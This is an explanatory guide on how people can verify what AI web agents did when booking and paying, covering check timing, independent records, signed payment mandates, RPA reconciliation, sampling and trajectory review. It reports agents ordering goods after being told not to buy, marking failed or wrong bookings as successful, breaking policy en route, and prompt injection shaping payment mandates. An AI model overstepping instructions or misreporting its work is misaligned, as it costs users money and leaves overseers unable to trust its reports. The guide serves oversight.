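A later check can reveal more, because more of the transaction has settled, but it leaves less time to put things right. Let v be the moment an error becomes visible, d the last moment at which the user can undo it cheaply, and a the time needed to act. A check at time t is useful for that error only if

v ≤ t ≤ d − a

Suppose the hotel allows free cancellation until 18:00 on 10 March. The errors then have quite different windows:

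| Error | Visible from | Cheap to undo until |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates or a second booking | The booking | 10 March, 18:00 |
| A non-refundable rate | The review page before payment | The click on "Book" |
| The hotel declines | Its reply | Similar rooms sell out or cost more |
| An unwanted free trial | The welcome email | The first charge |
| An extra fee at the desk | Check-out | No cheap way; the user has to dispute it |

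The non-refundable rate is the first thing to check, because it also removes the chance to fix the other errors for free. If the dates are wrong, the user can cancel a refundable booking at no charge, but a non-refundable one can cost them the whole $396. It is usually too late to avoid that charge by the time the confirmation arrives, so the agent should show the user the cancellation terms before it clicks "Book".

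The law sometimes gives buyers time to reconsider. eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, part of the US federal regulations, covers flights reserved at least a week before departure. For at least 24 hours, the airline must either hold the reservation at the quoted fare without payment or allow cancellation without penalty. Because the airline chooses which to offer, a ticket already paid for may not be cancellable free of charge. The travel guide The Vacationer says the rule applies only to flights booked directly with airlines, so a user could lose this protection if an agent books through an intermediary to save $5. Even where the rule does allow cancellation, a user who checks on Sunday may be too late to cancel a flight the agent booked on Friday evening.

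European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases. This would normally cover a suitcase but generally not a hotel room. The *Return policy* of Pandatour, a Romanian travel agency, explains that accommodation, transport and leisure activities booked for fixed dates are usually exempt. A user who relied on the 14 days might be able to cancel the room only if the hotel's own rate allows it.

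A single check just before the hotel's free-cancellation deadline may come too late, even though most errors will be visible by then. The user could still cancel a booking for the wrong dates, but rooms for the right dates may have sold out, and an unwanted trial may already have become a paid subscription.

### When to check the hotel booking

For a room booked on 10 February, a reasonable schedule would be:

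1. **Immediately.** Do the account check described earlier, starting with the cancellation terms, and put the deadline in a calendar with the hotel's time zone (about two and a half minutes).
2. **The next day.** Reload the bookings list. See whether "pending" has become "confirmed", whether a second booking has appeared after a timeout, and whether any welcome emails have arrived (45 seconds).
3. **On 8 March.** Open the booking again and compare its status, dates and total with the request. This leaves two days to cancel or to call the hotel (45 seconds).
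4. **On the card statement, about a week after check-out.** Look for one captured payment of the agreed amount, with no pending entry left over and no extra fees (30 seconds).

This takes about four and a half minutes in total, compared with twelve minutes to book the room by hand. Using an agent accounts for only part of the four and a half minutes, because a careful person who booked by hand would also want to do the last two checks. A hotel can decline a booking or add a fee at the desk no matter who filled in the form.

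If the status is still "pending" on 8 March, the user should call the hotel that day. The user could also book a second refundable room as a backup, but would then have to cancel one of the two before its cancellation deadline.

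## Records kept by merchants, banks and online services

The card statement is the last check on that schedule and the first that depends on neither the agent nor the hotel's website. The bank records the charge whether a person or an agent clicked "Book". Merchants and online platforms also keep their own records, such as reservation entries and lists of sign-ins. These records are usually better evidence than anything the agent wrote if the agent made a mistake, but they can be worse if the service made it.

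### Would the same error corrupt this record?

A record is independent of an error if the error would not affect the record. For example, if an agent books a hotel room for 19 March but mistakes the date for 12 March, its summary will be wrong, but the hotel's order page will still show 19 March.

The table applies the test to seven records and three errors. In the first error, the agent misreads a page. In the second, the site displays a booking that it never stored. In the third, the review page shows $396, but a fault in the hotel's system changes the price to $418. An audit log is a list of sign-ins, orders and changes that a service's computers write automatically, with the time of each.

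| Record | Does a misreading by the agent corrupt it? | Does a booking that the site never stored? | Does a price that the hotel's system changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Yes | Yes | Depends on which page the agent copied |
| A screenshot the agent took | No | Yes | Not if it shows the review page |
| The order page, read by the same agent | Yes | No, if freshly loaded | Yes |
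| The order page, read by the user | No | No, if freshly loaded | Yes |
| An email from the hotel | No | Usually not | Yes |
| The bank statement | No | No | Yes |
| The platform's audit log | No | No | Probably |

The order page appears twice because it matters who reads it. An agent that has mistaken "Request received" for a confirmation could easily do so again. In a made-up example, the agent misreads the status of one booking in 50 and a person misreads one in 200, for unrelated reasons. Both will misread the same booking once in 10,000. If the agent instead reads the page twice and repeats half its mistakes, it will be wrong both times for one booking in 100.

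In the case of the changed price, the order page, the email and the bank statement all show $418, but all three got the figure from the hotel's system, so their agreement is weak evidence that $418 was the agreed price. The agent's screenshot of the review page is probably the only record of the agreed price, so when the hotel is at fault, the independent evidence can come from the agent's own records.

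Researchers who test agents also have reasons to avoid the agents' own logs. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded effects on the web pages to measure how often attacks on web agents succeed. Agents differ in what they log and in the format they use, which could bias a comparison, and commercial agents may not reveal their internal steps.

### Which questions each record can answer

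An independent record may still lack the detail that the user needs. This table shows what the same seven records normally contain.

| Record | Did it happen? | When? | How much? | Which item? | By whom? | On whose authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only |
| A screenshot the agent took | If taken afterwards | If a time is visible | Yes | Yes | Account only | No |
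| The order page, read by the same agent | If read correctly | If read correctly | If read correctly | If read correctly | Account only | No |
| The order page, read by the user | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Account only | No |
| An email from the hotel | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Account only | No |
| The bank statement | Payment only | Date of the charge | Yes | Seldom | Card only | No |
| The platform's audit log | Yes | To the second | Sometimes | Sometimes | Account, perhaps device | Seldom |

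No single row is enough for every dispute. To show that the hotel overcharged, the user needs the bank statement for the amount taken and the review page for the amount agreed. The last two columns are the weakest, and they matter most when the user says the agent acted without permission.

### Who clicked "Book"?

Attribution means establishing who performed an action. A hotel's log normally identifies an account, so if the agent uses the person's login, the log may not show which of them acted.

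Suppose the account contains two bookings, one made at 14:02 and the other at 14:09. The agent, the user or a partner who shares the account could have made the second. The log may include the network address and type of browser. An agent that runs on a remote computer, as ChatGPT's cloud browser does, will probably have a different address from the user, but an agent that works in the user's own browser may have the same address and browser type. If the agent's trajectory contains a click on "Book" at 14:02 and nothing at 14:09, somebody else probably made the second booking, unless the recording is incomplete or the site was slow to process a repeated request.

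At a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the US standards agency NIST said it had seen people share too many of their credentials with agents. It wants baseline requirements for identifying agents and telling them apart from people. Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov raised the related problem that an agent can sign in with a valid passkey without anyone having verified what it specifically intends to do.

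Luitel (2026) gives an example in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, a Fortune article from August. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show a charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction.

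A retailer's records may not show whether the user allowed a purchase, partly because of standing permissions. Many sites give an application an access token, a piece of data that lets it into the user's account without the password. The user may have approved this weeks ago. If the token allows purchases, the retailer will complete the order even if the user told the agent today not to buy anything, because only the agent company has that instruction. If the agent had its own account, the records would show that it placed the order, but not whether the user had allowed it.

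### How a signed authorization works

Signed payment authorizations are meant to record the user's permission in a form that merchants and payment companies can check. They rely on digital signatures, which are codes that the signer calculates from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the document and whether the text has changed since.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the signed documents mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card. (*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an earlier version with an "Intent Mandate" and a "Cart Mandate".) If the user is present, a hotel booking would go roughly like this:

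1. The agent puts the room in a cart. The hotel signs a description of the cart, which commits it to provide what the cart contains.
2. The agent fills in the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the signed cart, a code that reveals changes as a checksum does.
3. A "trusted surface" displays the mandates. This is a screen that ordinary program code controls, with no language model involved. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs.
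4. The company that supplies the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token. The agent sends this token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel.
5. The hotel checks the mandate against its current cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same cart.
6. The hotel signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

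In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hash from the hotel's signed cart and check that both mandates refer to it. Each receipt must also match its own mandate. If the hotel charged $418, the signed cart and the Payment Mandate would still show $396. If the agent had put 19 March in the cart and the user approved it without noticing, the same documents would support the hotel.

The user can also sign the mandates in advance and leave. They then contain limits instead of a finished cart, along with the agent's public key. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the final purchase with its own key, and the hotel and payment companies check the purchase against the limits. Having separate signatures for the user and the agent also helps with attribution.

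AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits defined so far. They cover only some of the hotel request:

| Part of the request | Can the standard limits express it? |
|---|---|
| At most $400 in total | Yes, as a maximum payment |
| One room and no extras | Yes, if the room has an item code; any additional item in the cart breaks the limit |
| Refundable | Only if the refundable rate has its own item code |
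| From 12 to 14 March | Only through the item code; the standard date limit concerns the payment |
| Two adults | Only through the item code |
| No second booking | Not as a limit on the cart; the agent's software has to avoid reusing the mandate, and payment companies may reject a reuse |

Developers can define further limits, such as one on cancellation terms. A hotel that doesn't recognize a limit must treat the purchase as failing it, and can then ask the user to approve the booking directly. This is safer than ignoring the limit, but the user has to come back to give that approval.

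These signatures also have some weaknesses under the independence test. The agent fills in the mandates, so the user has to catch any misunderstanding of the request on the approval screen. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then proves that the provider recorded an approval, but a fault in the provider's approval screen could corrupt that record. One company can also perform every role in an AP2 transaction, and the matching documents would then all come from the same source.

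An attacker may also manipulate the agent before the user signs the mandate. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) cites tests in which prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) influenced how the agent wrote the mandate. The signature would then protect the wrong terms. AP2 is designed on the assumption that prompt injection can't be reliably prevented, so it uses the limits to contain the damage. For example, a $400 maximum would still stop a $4,000 purchase.

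### What was live by late 2026

Very little of this was available to someone whose agent booked through an ordinary hotel website. The August 2026 copy of AP2's documentation offers sample programs that imitate real payment companies, and describes purchases fully delegated to agents as coming "in the near future". The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes version 0.2 as a pre-release. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for its work on passkeys, is now responsible for developing AP2 further. AP2 works alongside Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to shops. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 26 sites had adopted that standard.

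Card networks have their own schemes. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) describes Agent Pay, which Mastercard launched in April 2025. An agent must be registered and verified before it can pay, and it uses digital card credentials tied to an individual user. These credentials can help show which agent paid and for whom, but they don't by themselves show what the user asked for. Mastercard and Google developed a separate standard, Verifiable Intent, to log the actions the user authorized.

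A day after Mastercard's launch, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, which also replaces card numbers with special credentials for agents. In September 2026, Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* described the Google, Mastercard and Visa programs as active but still in development. McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the two card networks and the payment company Ant were trying to make their protocols work together.

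American Express published Intent Intelligence, its framework for purchases made by AI shopping agents, on 13 October 2026. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the agent's software records the user's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the user approves them. The system then creates an identifier and a proof of the approval. The agent exchanges the proof for a payment credential, and American Express can check the purchase against the approved instructions. The company said it had no live integrations yet.

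Merchants, card issuers and networks don't currently exchange information routinely about what the user authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has drafted a framework for a shared service where the companies involved in a payment could look up what the user authorized, including budgets that cover several purchases. The draft was open for comments until 30 September. A later publication may add a standard signal that a payment involved an agent. PayPal describes the Payment Mandate as one way to send banks such a signal.

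Luitel argues that even if merchants adopted AP2 widely, it would not specify who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its evidence, or how anyone retrieves it later. Luitel proposes attaching a task reference to every request so that the agent company, the retailer and the payment service could connect their records of the same job. The retailer would check the order against the user's approved limits before completing it. In the shirt example, the retailer would block the purchase, and the user would get a plain-language receipt explaining why.

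A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but would not expressly require companies to link those records. Luitel notes that NIST's February draft covered agents inside organizations and left most consumer agents for later. Biometric Update reports that NIST has since decided to look at consumer uses too.

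Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. In June 2026, Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya said that companies were negotiating this with each other and had no standard for purchases the user didn't intend (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*).

### An intention that nobody wrote down

A signed record can't show that a purchase matched an intention the user never wrote down. The hotel request doesn't name a town, so the agent could book a room in the wrong city with every signature valid and every limit satisfied. The same is true if the user wanted a quiet room but assumed that was too obvious to mention.

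American Express plans to protect cardholders from some charges that result from agent errors. It warns that claims may not be available where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" or a "really nice" option. People often give agents such requests. A user can take half a minute to write down what "really nice" means, such as a guest rating of at least 8.5 and a private bathroom, so that the agent, the hotel and the card company have specific criteria to check.

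A signed record also can't show that the hotel provided what it described. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* notes that AP2 doesn't specify whether the recorded product matches the one delivered. If guests find a single bed they didn't book, the signed cart will support their complaint, but they can discover the problem only by seeing the room.

### When the service's own record is wrong

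Service records can also be wrong. The best-known example is Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu that the British Post Office used from 1999. It sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, largely on the basis of Horizon's figures. In 2019 the High Court found, in *Bates v Post Office*, that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the knowledge of the person running it. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

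Horizon would have failed the independence test because the question was whether a software fault had created the shortfall, and such a fault would also corrupt the software's own accounts. A branch printout that matched head office's figures proved nothing if Horizon had produced both. An independent check compares records made by different systems, such as Horizon's entry for a deposit and the customer's bank record. It wouldn't have caught every fault, but a mismatch would have given investigators a reason to examine the software before accusing anyone.

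A mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong. If the hotel's page shows $396 and the bank shows $418, the hotel may have added a local tax, charged for breakfast or made a mistake. The user has to ask for an itemized bill to find out.

### Getting hold of a useful record

The most informative records are often the hardest to obtain. A user can open the bookings list and the bank statement in a minute, but usually can't see the hotel's audit log. The hotel may refuse to share it or take weeks to answer. For a single hotel room, requesting the log makes sense only in a serious dispute. AP2 has no automatic way to retrieve a Checkout Mandate either, although its specification says one would be very useful.

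Records may also be deleted before anyone needs them. Under Microsoft's 30-day limit, for example, screenshots of a booking made on 10 February could be gone by 12 March, when the guests arrive and first learn about an extra fee. Saving the review page and cancellation terms on the day of the booking takes about 20 seconds.

Finally, bank entries often lack the detail needed to identify what the user bought. A line such as "MIRAMAR HTL 396.00" omits the dates, the number of guests and the cancellation terms. If the agent booked through an intermediary, the line may not even include the hotel's name.

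## Matching many transactions at once: the practice of robotic process automation

Someone who booked one hotel in a month can easily identify a bank entry such as "MIRAMAR HTL 396.00". A company that booked 200 rooms has to reconcile its own list with the bank's, which means matching two independently made records of the same transactions and explaining every difference. Azemi and Bala, in *Automating Financial Reconciliation*, put the time needed to do this by hand for a bank's card and cash-machine transactions at about 426 minutes a day.

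The bank automated this work with robotic process automation (RPA), which uses scripts, or "bots", to operate business software through its screens. A bot might open a spreadsheet, copy an invoice number, paste it into an accounting program and press "Save". *Agentic Business Process Management* (2025) describes RPA as a way to automate simple, rule-based tasks on a large scale. A bot can't learn from data or make judgments, according to Deloitte's *Refocus your robotic process automation lens*, a guide to controls over financial reporting. Companies used bots for years before language-model agents existed. Because the bots changed financial records, companies had to satisfy auditors that the results were right. Most of the controls they used are older than RPA.

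### One queue entry for each booking

Suppose a company wants agents to make 200 hotel bookings for a trade fair. Each booking is for a refundable double room for two adults, for two nights from 12 March. The company has already chosen the hotels and approved a price of $380 per booking, including tax.

An RPA team would put these bookings in a work queue, with one entry for each. The bot takes an entry, does the work, sets its status and takes the next one. In UiPath's software, an entry starts as "New", changes to "In Progress", and normally ends as "Successful" or "Failed". If it stays in progress for about 24 hours, it becomes "Abandoned". Every entry has one status at a time, so the counts for each status must add up to 200. If 188 are successful, nine have failed and two are in progress, one entry is missing. In the queues described in Microsoft's *Manage work queues*, users can also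 give each entry a reference unique within the queue, which should help prevent the same booking from being queued twice.

The process doing the work also sets the "Successful" status, which is a weakness because it makes the status asserted evidence, like an agent's "Done". UiPath has separate statuses for human review, but a reviewer can use them only on entries that have failed or been abandoned, so a booking that the bot wrongly marks as successful never reaches the reviewer this way. This weakness matters more with agents, since even the stronger system that Kumar and colleagues tested ended most of its failed runs with a claim of success.

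### Two kinds of exception

When a bot can't finish an entry, it records an exception. UiPath illustrates the two main kinds with a bot that copies employees' phone numbers into a financial application. If the application freezes, the bot records an application exception, which other companies call a system or IT exception. The application may work a minute later, so retrying makes sense. If a phone number is missing a digit, the bot records a business exception. The application will reject the number every time, so someone has to correct it.

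UiPath can therefore retry application exceptions automatically, but by default it doesn't retry business exceptions. Microsoft offers automatic retries for IT exceptions, and ServiceNow's *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub* describes the same restriction. In the hotel example, a page that doesn't load is a system exception. A hotel with no refundable double room left at $380 is a business exception, because retrying won't make one available.

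An automatic retry can cause a double booking if the site freezes after the click on "Book". Retrying is safer in UiPath's case of a frozen application, because the bot hasn't yet entered the number. For bookings, the process should retry automatically only up to the commit step. After that, it has to check for an existing booking before trying again, and pass the entry to a person if it can't tell whether one exists.

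Entries that a person must handle go into an exception queue. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) recommends that a bot log a business error on one item and continue with the next, so that one bad entry doesn't hold up the rest. In Microsoft's system, someone can put the entry "On hold", fix the problem and return it to the main queue. If nine of the 200 bookings need five minutes each, the fixes take 45 minutes. The people who make them must still know how to book a room by hand. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, which describes an interview study, employees who rely on bots may forget how to do the work themselves.

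### Totals, then individual bookings

A control total is a number that describes a whole batch, such as a count or a sum. The company calculates it before the run from the approved list, and again afterwards from the hotels' records, not from the agents' own log. Here the expected totals are 200 bookings, 400 nights and $76,000.

If one booking is missing, the hotels' records add up to 199 bookings, 398 nights and $75,620. A reviewer can tell from these totals that something is wrong, but not which traveler has no room.

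Now suppose the agents booked nothing for one traveler and booked the same $380 room twice for another. The totals are still 200 bookings, 400 nights and $76,000, so they don't reveal either error. Item-level matching catches both, because a program checks that each entry on the approved list has exactly one hotel record with the same name, hotel, dates and price. It finds no record for the first traveler and two for the second.

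In a third case, an agent books a single room that also costs $380. The booking passes both the totals check and the item-level match because the program compares everything except the room type.

| Error | Count and sum | Match on name, hotel, dates and price |
|---|---|---|
| One booking missing | Caught | Caught |
| One missing and one made twice | Missed | Caught |
| A single room at the price of a double | Missed | Missed |

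Matching on room type as well would catch the single room if the hotels' records include the room type. If a hotel records both rooms as "STD", someone has to ask the hotel.

Errors also cancelled out in a real comparison of a script and an agent. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) had both collect breast-imaging reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website. They ran the job twice, a week apart, and compared the results with a list of the 71 reports that each run should have collected. The rates they give imply that in the first round the agent missed five of these reports and downloaded seven documents that it shouldn't have. A count would have shown 73 documents instead of 71, a surplus of two, although the agent had made 12 errors.

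Success rates for the individual steps were even less informative. Both the script and the agent scored 100% for logging in, finding patients and downloading every expected report. The download score is hard to reconcile with the five reports the agent missed. Schulz and colleagues found the errors only by comparing individual documents with the list.

### Order, delivery and invoice

Companies often make a three-way match before they pay for goods: a clerk compares the order, the warehouse's record of what arrived, and the supplier's invoice. If a company orders ten chairs, receives eight and is billed for ten, the invoice matches the order, but the delivery record shows that the bill is too high.

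For hotel bookings, the approved list serves as the order, and what the guests found when they arrived serves as the delivery record. Comparing the list with the invoice reveals a room that cost $418 instead of $380, and comparing the stays with the invoice reveals a charge for a room that nobody used. Two adults who were given a single room will certainly report it, so that error is found too.

By then it is 12 March, and the hotel may be full. A three-way match protects the company from paying a wrong bill, but it comes too late to get the right room. Before the stay, the hotel's confirmation has to replace the delivery record, although it can't show which room the guests will get.

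### Who does the matching

Auditors also want one person to run a process and another to reconcile its results. Someone who does both can hide a mistake or, more often, repeat the misunderstanding that caused it. For the same reason, the booking agent should not be able to change the approved list or the matching program. A second copy of the same model is only partly independent as a checker, because it may repeat the first copy's misreadings.

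The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) is an audit of the General Services Administration, the US agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. The agency had 119 active bots in December 2022. Its policy required the people who ran the bots to review their activity logs every week for logic and processing errors, but they never did because they had no access to the logs. The agency also didn't develop the automatic monitoring or complete the annual reviews that the policy required. In February 2023, it removed all three requirements from the policy.

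Even if the weekly reviews had taken place, they would have separated duties poorly, because the reviewers ran the bots themselves. The inspector general warned that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed, though the audit doesn't report that this had happened. According to FedScoop, the agency replied that its controls made such damage "technically impossible". The audit shows that for years the agency had a written control that nobody could carry out.

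Reports about bots can also go unchecked. The US housing department, HUD, claimed that 14 bots were saving 13,644 working hours a year. Its inspector general found seven distinct bots and 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). Counting the bots in use would have exposed the error in the number of bots, though not the error in the hours saved.

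Reconciliation can also reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two US Army systems' records of the same accounting corrections did not reconcile, and it recommended that officials find out why. This case did not involve bots, but a company with 199 hotel records for 200 approved bookings would likewise still have to find out which traveler has no room.

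### What a clean sample can show

Matching misses errors like the single room, so someone should also open some of the bookings. Reading a hotel booking takes about two minutes, while making one takes twelve. Alexiou (2020) is therefore too pessimistic about this case in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation*, which argues that checking a bot thoroughly means doing its work again and so removes its benefit. Reading all 200 bookings would still take 6 hours and 40 minutes. A random sample takes less time, but it leaves more doubt than people tend to expect.

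Let p be the share of bookings that are wrong. If a reviewer picks n of them at random, the chance that all n are correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 95% confidence, the highest error rate compatible with a clean sample is the p for which this chance is 5%. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 clean bookings, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. Two hours of checking without finding a mistake is therefore still compatible with ten wrong bookings in 200. (An exact calculation lowers this to eight, because 60 is a large part of 200.) In a much larger stream of bookings, it would take about 300 clean items to show that the error rate is below 1%.

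The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. Alexiou argues that people tend to agree with bots, especially when the bots are seldom wrong. If reviewers notice only a share d of the errors, the limit rises to about 3/(d × n). For example, if d is one half and the reviewer finds no errors in 60 bookings, the limit on the error rate is about 10%. A company can estimate d by slipping a few bookings with known errors into the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds.

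The sample also has to be random. If the agent picks it, or the reviewer takes the first 60 on the list, the calculation no longer applies. Sixty bookings at the same hotel, for example, would reveal very little about the other bookings.

### Where an agent differs from a script

Bots and agents both click through software designed for people, and controls that only compare records work for both. A missing booking lowers the count whether a script or an agent missed it, and item-level matching and separate reviewers are equally useful with either. Controls that depend on how the bot behaves need more changes to work for agents.

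Scripts tend to repeat their mistakes. A script that reads 12/3 as 3 December will probably book the wrong date 200 times, which is serious but easy to notice. Its errors also tend to have one cause. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, the script downloaded five wrong documents over the two rounds. The logs showed that it sometimes selected the wrong part of the page, or a part that was still loading. After the researchers corrected the selection, they saw no more of these errors in later tests. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The agent used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, on a single website, so newer agents may well be more consistent.

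Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found the same unevenness in a larger test. An agent using GPT-5 attempted each computer task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, despite having the same instructions. They also removed the randomness from three smaller models' choice of words, but all three still failed some tasks that they had completed in another run.

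If a script handles one double room at the Hotel Miramar correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, as long as the website stays the same. An agent's success with one room is weaker evidence about the next, so the company needs to check a random sample from every batch. Earlier samples are out of date once the model or instructions change. More precise instructions help. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

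A script can also take only the actions its programmer wrote. If the button for the refundable rate is missing, the script will normally stop and record an exception. An agent can look for another way, which is why people use agents, but it may choose the non-refundable rate and mark the entry as successful. No person then sees the business exception. To restore this control, a separate program has to check the rate and the total against the approved entry before letting the agent click "Book".

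Because an agent can depart further from its task than a script can, the matching also has to run in both directions. Starting from the approved list reveals missing bookings, while checking that every charge on the card statement has an approved entry reveals an $18 insurance policy that nobody ordered. Neither check reveals side effects that leave no charge or booking, such as a message to the hotel.

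RPA also works best on uniform tasks. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) lists standardized steps, stable systems and few exceptions among the signs that a process is suitable. For such work, a script may be the better choice. In the test by Schulz and colleagues, the script took 16 seconds per patient and cost $0.03 per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost $0.19.

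Companies are more likely to want agents for varied work, where expected totals are harder to calculate. If the company asks for "a suitable hotel for at most $400" instead of approving each price, it knows only that the sum should not exceed $80,000. A missing booking lowers the sum, which stays under that limit, so the company can detect the error only by counting the bookings.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over RPA*, guidance from the publisher of a widely used framework for company controls, assumes that a company already has strong controls over its other work. But a private user booking a single room has no separate reviewer and no batch of transactions to total, and the closest thing to an approved list is the original request.

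## Step-by-step review of a recorded run by a person

A private user has no batch totals to compare but may well have a recording of the run. Trajectory review means going through the recorded steps to judge whether the agent did the task correctly. This is slow, whereas checking the account afresh, as described earlier, takes little more than two minutes, so the recording is worth opening only for questions that the account can't answer.

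### When the account is not enough

The account falls short in four situations:

| Situation | In the hotel example | Where to look in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| The user restricted the route | "Compare at least three hotels before booking" | The pages the agent opened before the booking form |
| The effect left nothing to inspect | The agent may have given the hotel a mobile number | Every step where the agent typed something |
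| The log and the account disagree | The log says 14 March, the booking says 19 March | The screenshots before and after that step |
| The answer depends on a search | "Book the cheapest suitable room" | The search location, filters, sort order and how far the agent scrolled |

An agent can reach the right final state and still break rules on the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined simulated airline and retail tasks that three models had completed successfully, according to the benchmark τ-bench. Between 27% and 78% of these successes included a violation, such as an action the company's policy forbade or a false statement about that policy. Some lesser faults, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, also counted as violations. GPT-5 made the judgments, so some may be wrong. The agents used structured commands instead of clicking through websites.

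A broken rule isn't always serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes runs with a perfect final score in which the agent skipped a compulsory calculator tool. In one, it added $248 and $259 itself and correctly got $507. Users should have a reason for restricting how an agent does a task, because checking that it followed the restriction takes much longer than checking the result.

When the log and the user's hotel account disagree, the account shows what the hotel has on file. The recording can show how the error arose, which matters if the user has to prove that the hotel's site changed the date. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as travel planning. The most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the listed action and the screenshot. In one run, the listed action was a click on 4 July, but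 the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

Incomplete searches are the least obvious case. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It applied the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A user who opened the listing would find a real apartment at the stated price. They would have to look at the search to discover that Detroit might have a cheaper one.

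### Three things called replay

"Replay" can mean viewing the recording, repeating the steps by hand, or having software re-execute them.

Viewing the recording changes nothing on the website, and it is the only one of the three methods that shows what happened during the run. Someone who repeats the steps by hand sees the site as it is now. This works well for checking a search for the cheapest apartment if the listings haven't changed. For a hotel booking, the person can repeat the search and read the cancellation terms, but has to stop before clicking "Book".

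In re-execution, a program repeats the recorded clicks and typing on the site. If one of those clicks is on "Book", the browser sends a new booking request, which the server may well treat as a separate order. The hotel could then have two valid bookings, and the user could owe $792 instead of $396.

Re-executing a purchase also gives poor evidence about the original run. If the first run booked the last hotel room, the second will fail, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the first failed too. If the second run succeeds, it shows only that the steps work now.

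Stopping the program just before "Book" removes the largest risk, but earlier steps can also have effects, such as putting a second item in a cart or sending the hotel the same message twice. Rerunning a recording is reasonable on a test copy of a site that researchers can reset, or for steps that only search, filter and scroll.

### What a recording leaves out

Even an accurate recording is incomplete. Screenshots normally show only the visible part of the page, so a ticked insurance box further down may not appear in any of them. Magentic-UI, the agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, takes screenshots at regular intervals. Between two screenshots, a pop-up could open and close, or the calendar could return to its old dates.

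Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that Magentic-UI sometimes took a screenshot before the page had loaded, or cited text that it had not scrolled to. They replaced these screenshots by hand for one of their studies, so the participants had better evidence than ordinary users would have.

A recording of the screen also doesn't show what the browser sent to the server or what the server stored. Even if no step shows the agent typing a phone number, the browser may have filled one in automatically and sent it to the hotel. The recording can't show sources that the agent never opened either. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

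### What reviewers missed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who already knew such agents. In the first, each participant ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. The researchers then checked whether the person and the agent together had reached the right result, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

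- **Put a Hawaiian pizza in a cart:** 1 of 9 attempts was wrong, the pizza-cart case described earlier.
- **Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file:** 5 of 10 were wrong. The agent usually failed to scroll to the examples in the appetizer section, although its heading was visible.
- **Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes:** 10 of 12 were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

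Some participants had doubts but did not follow them up. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

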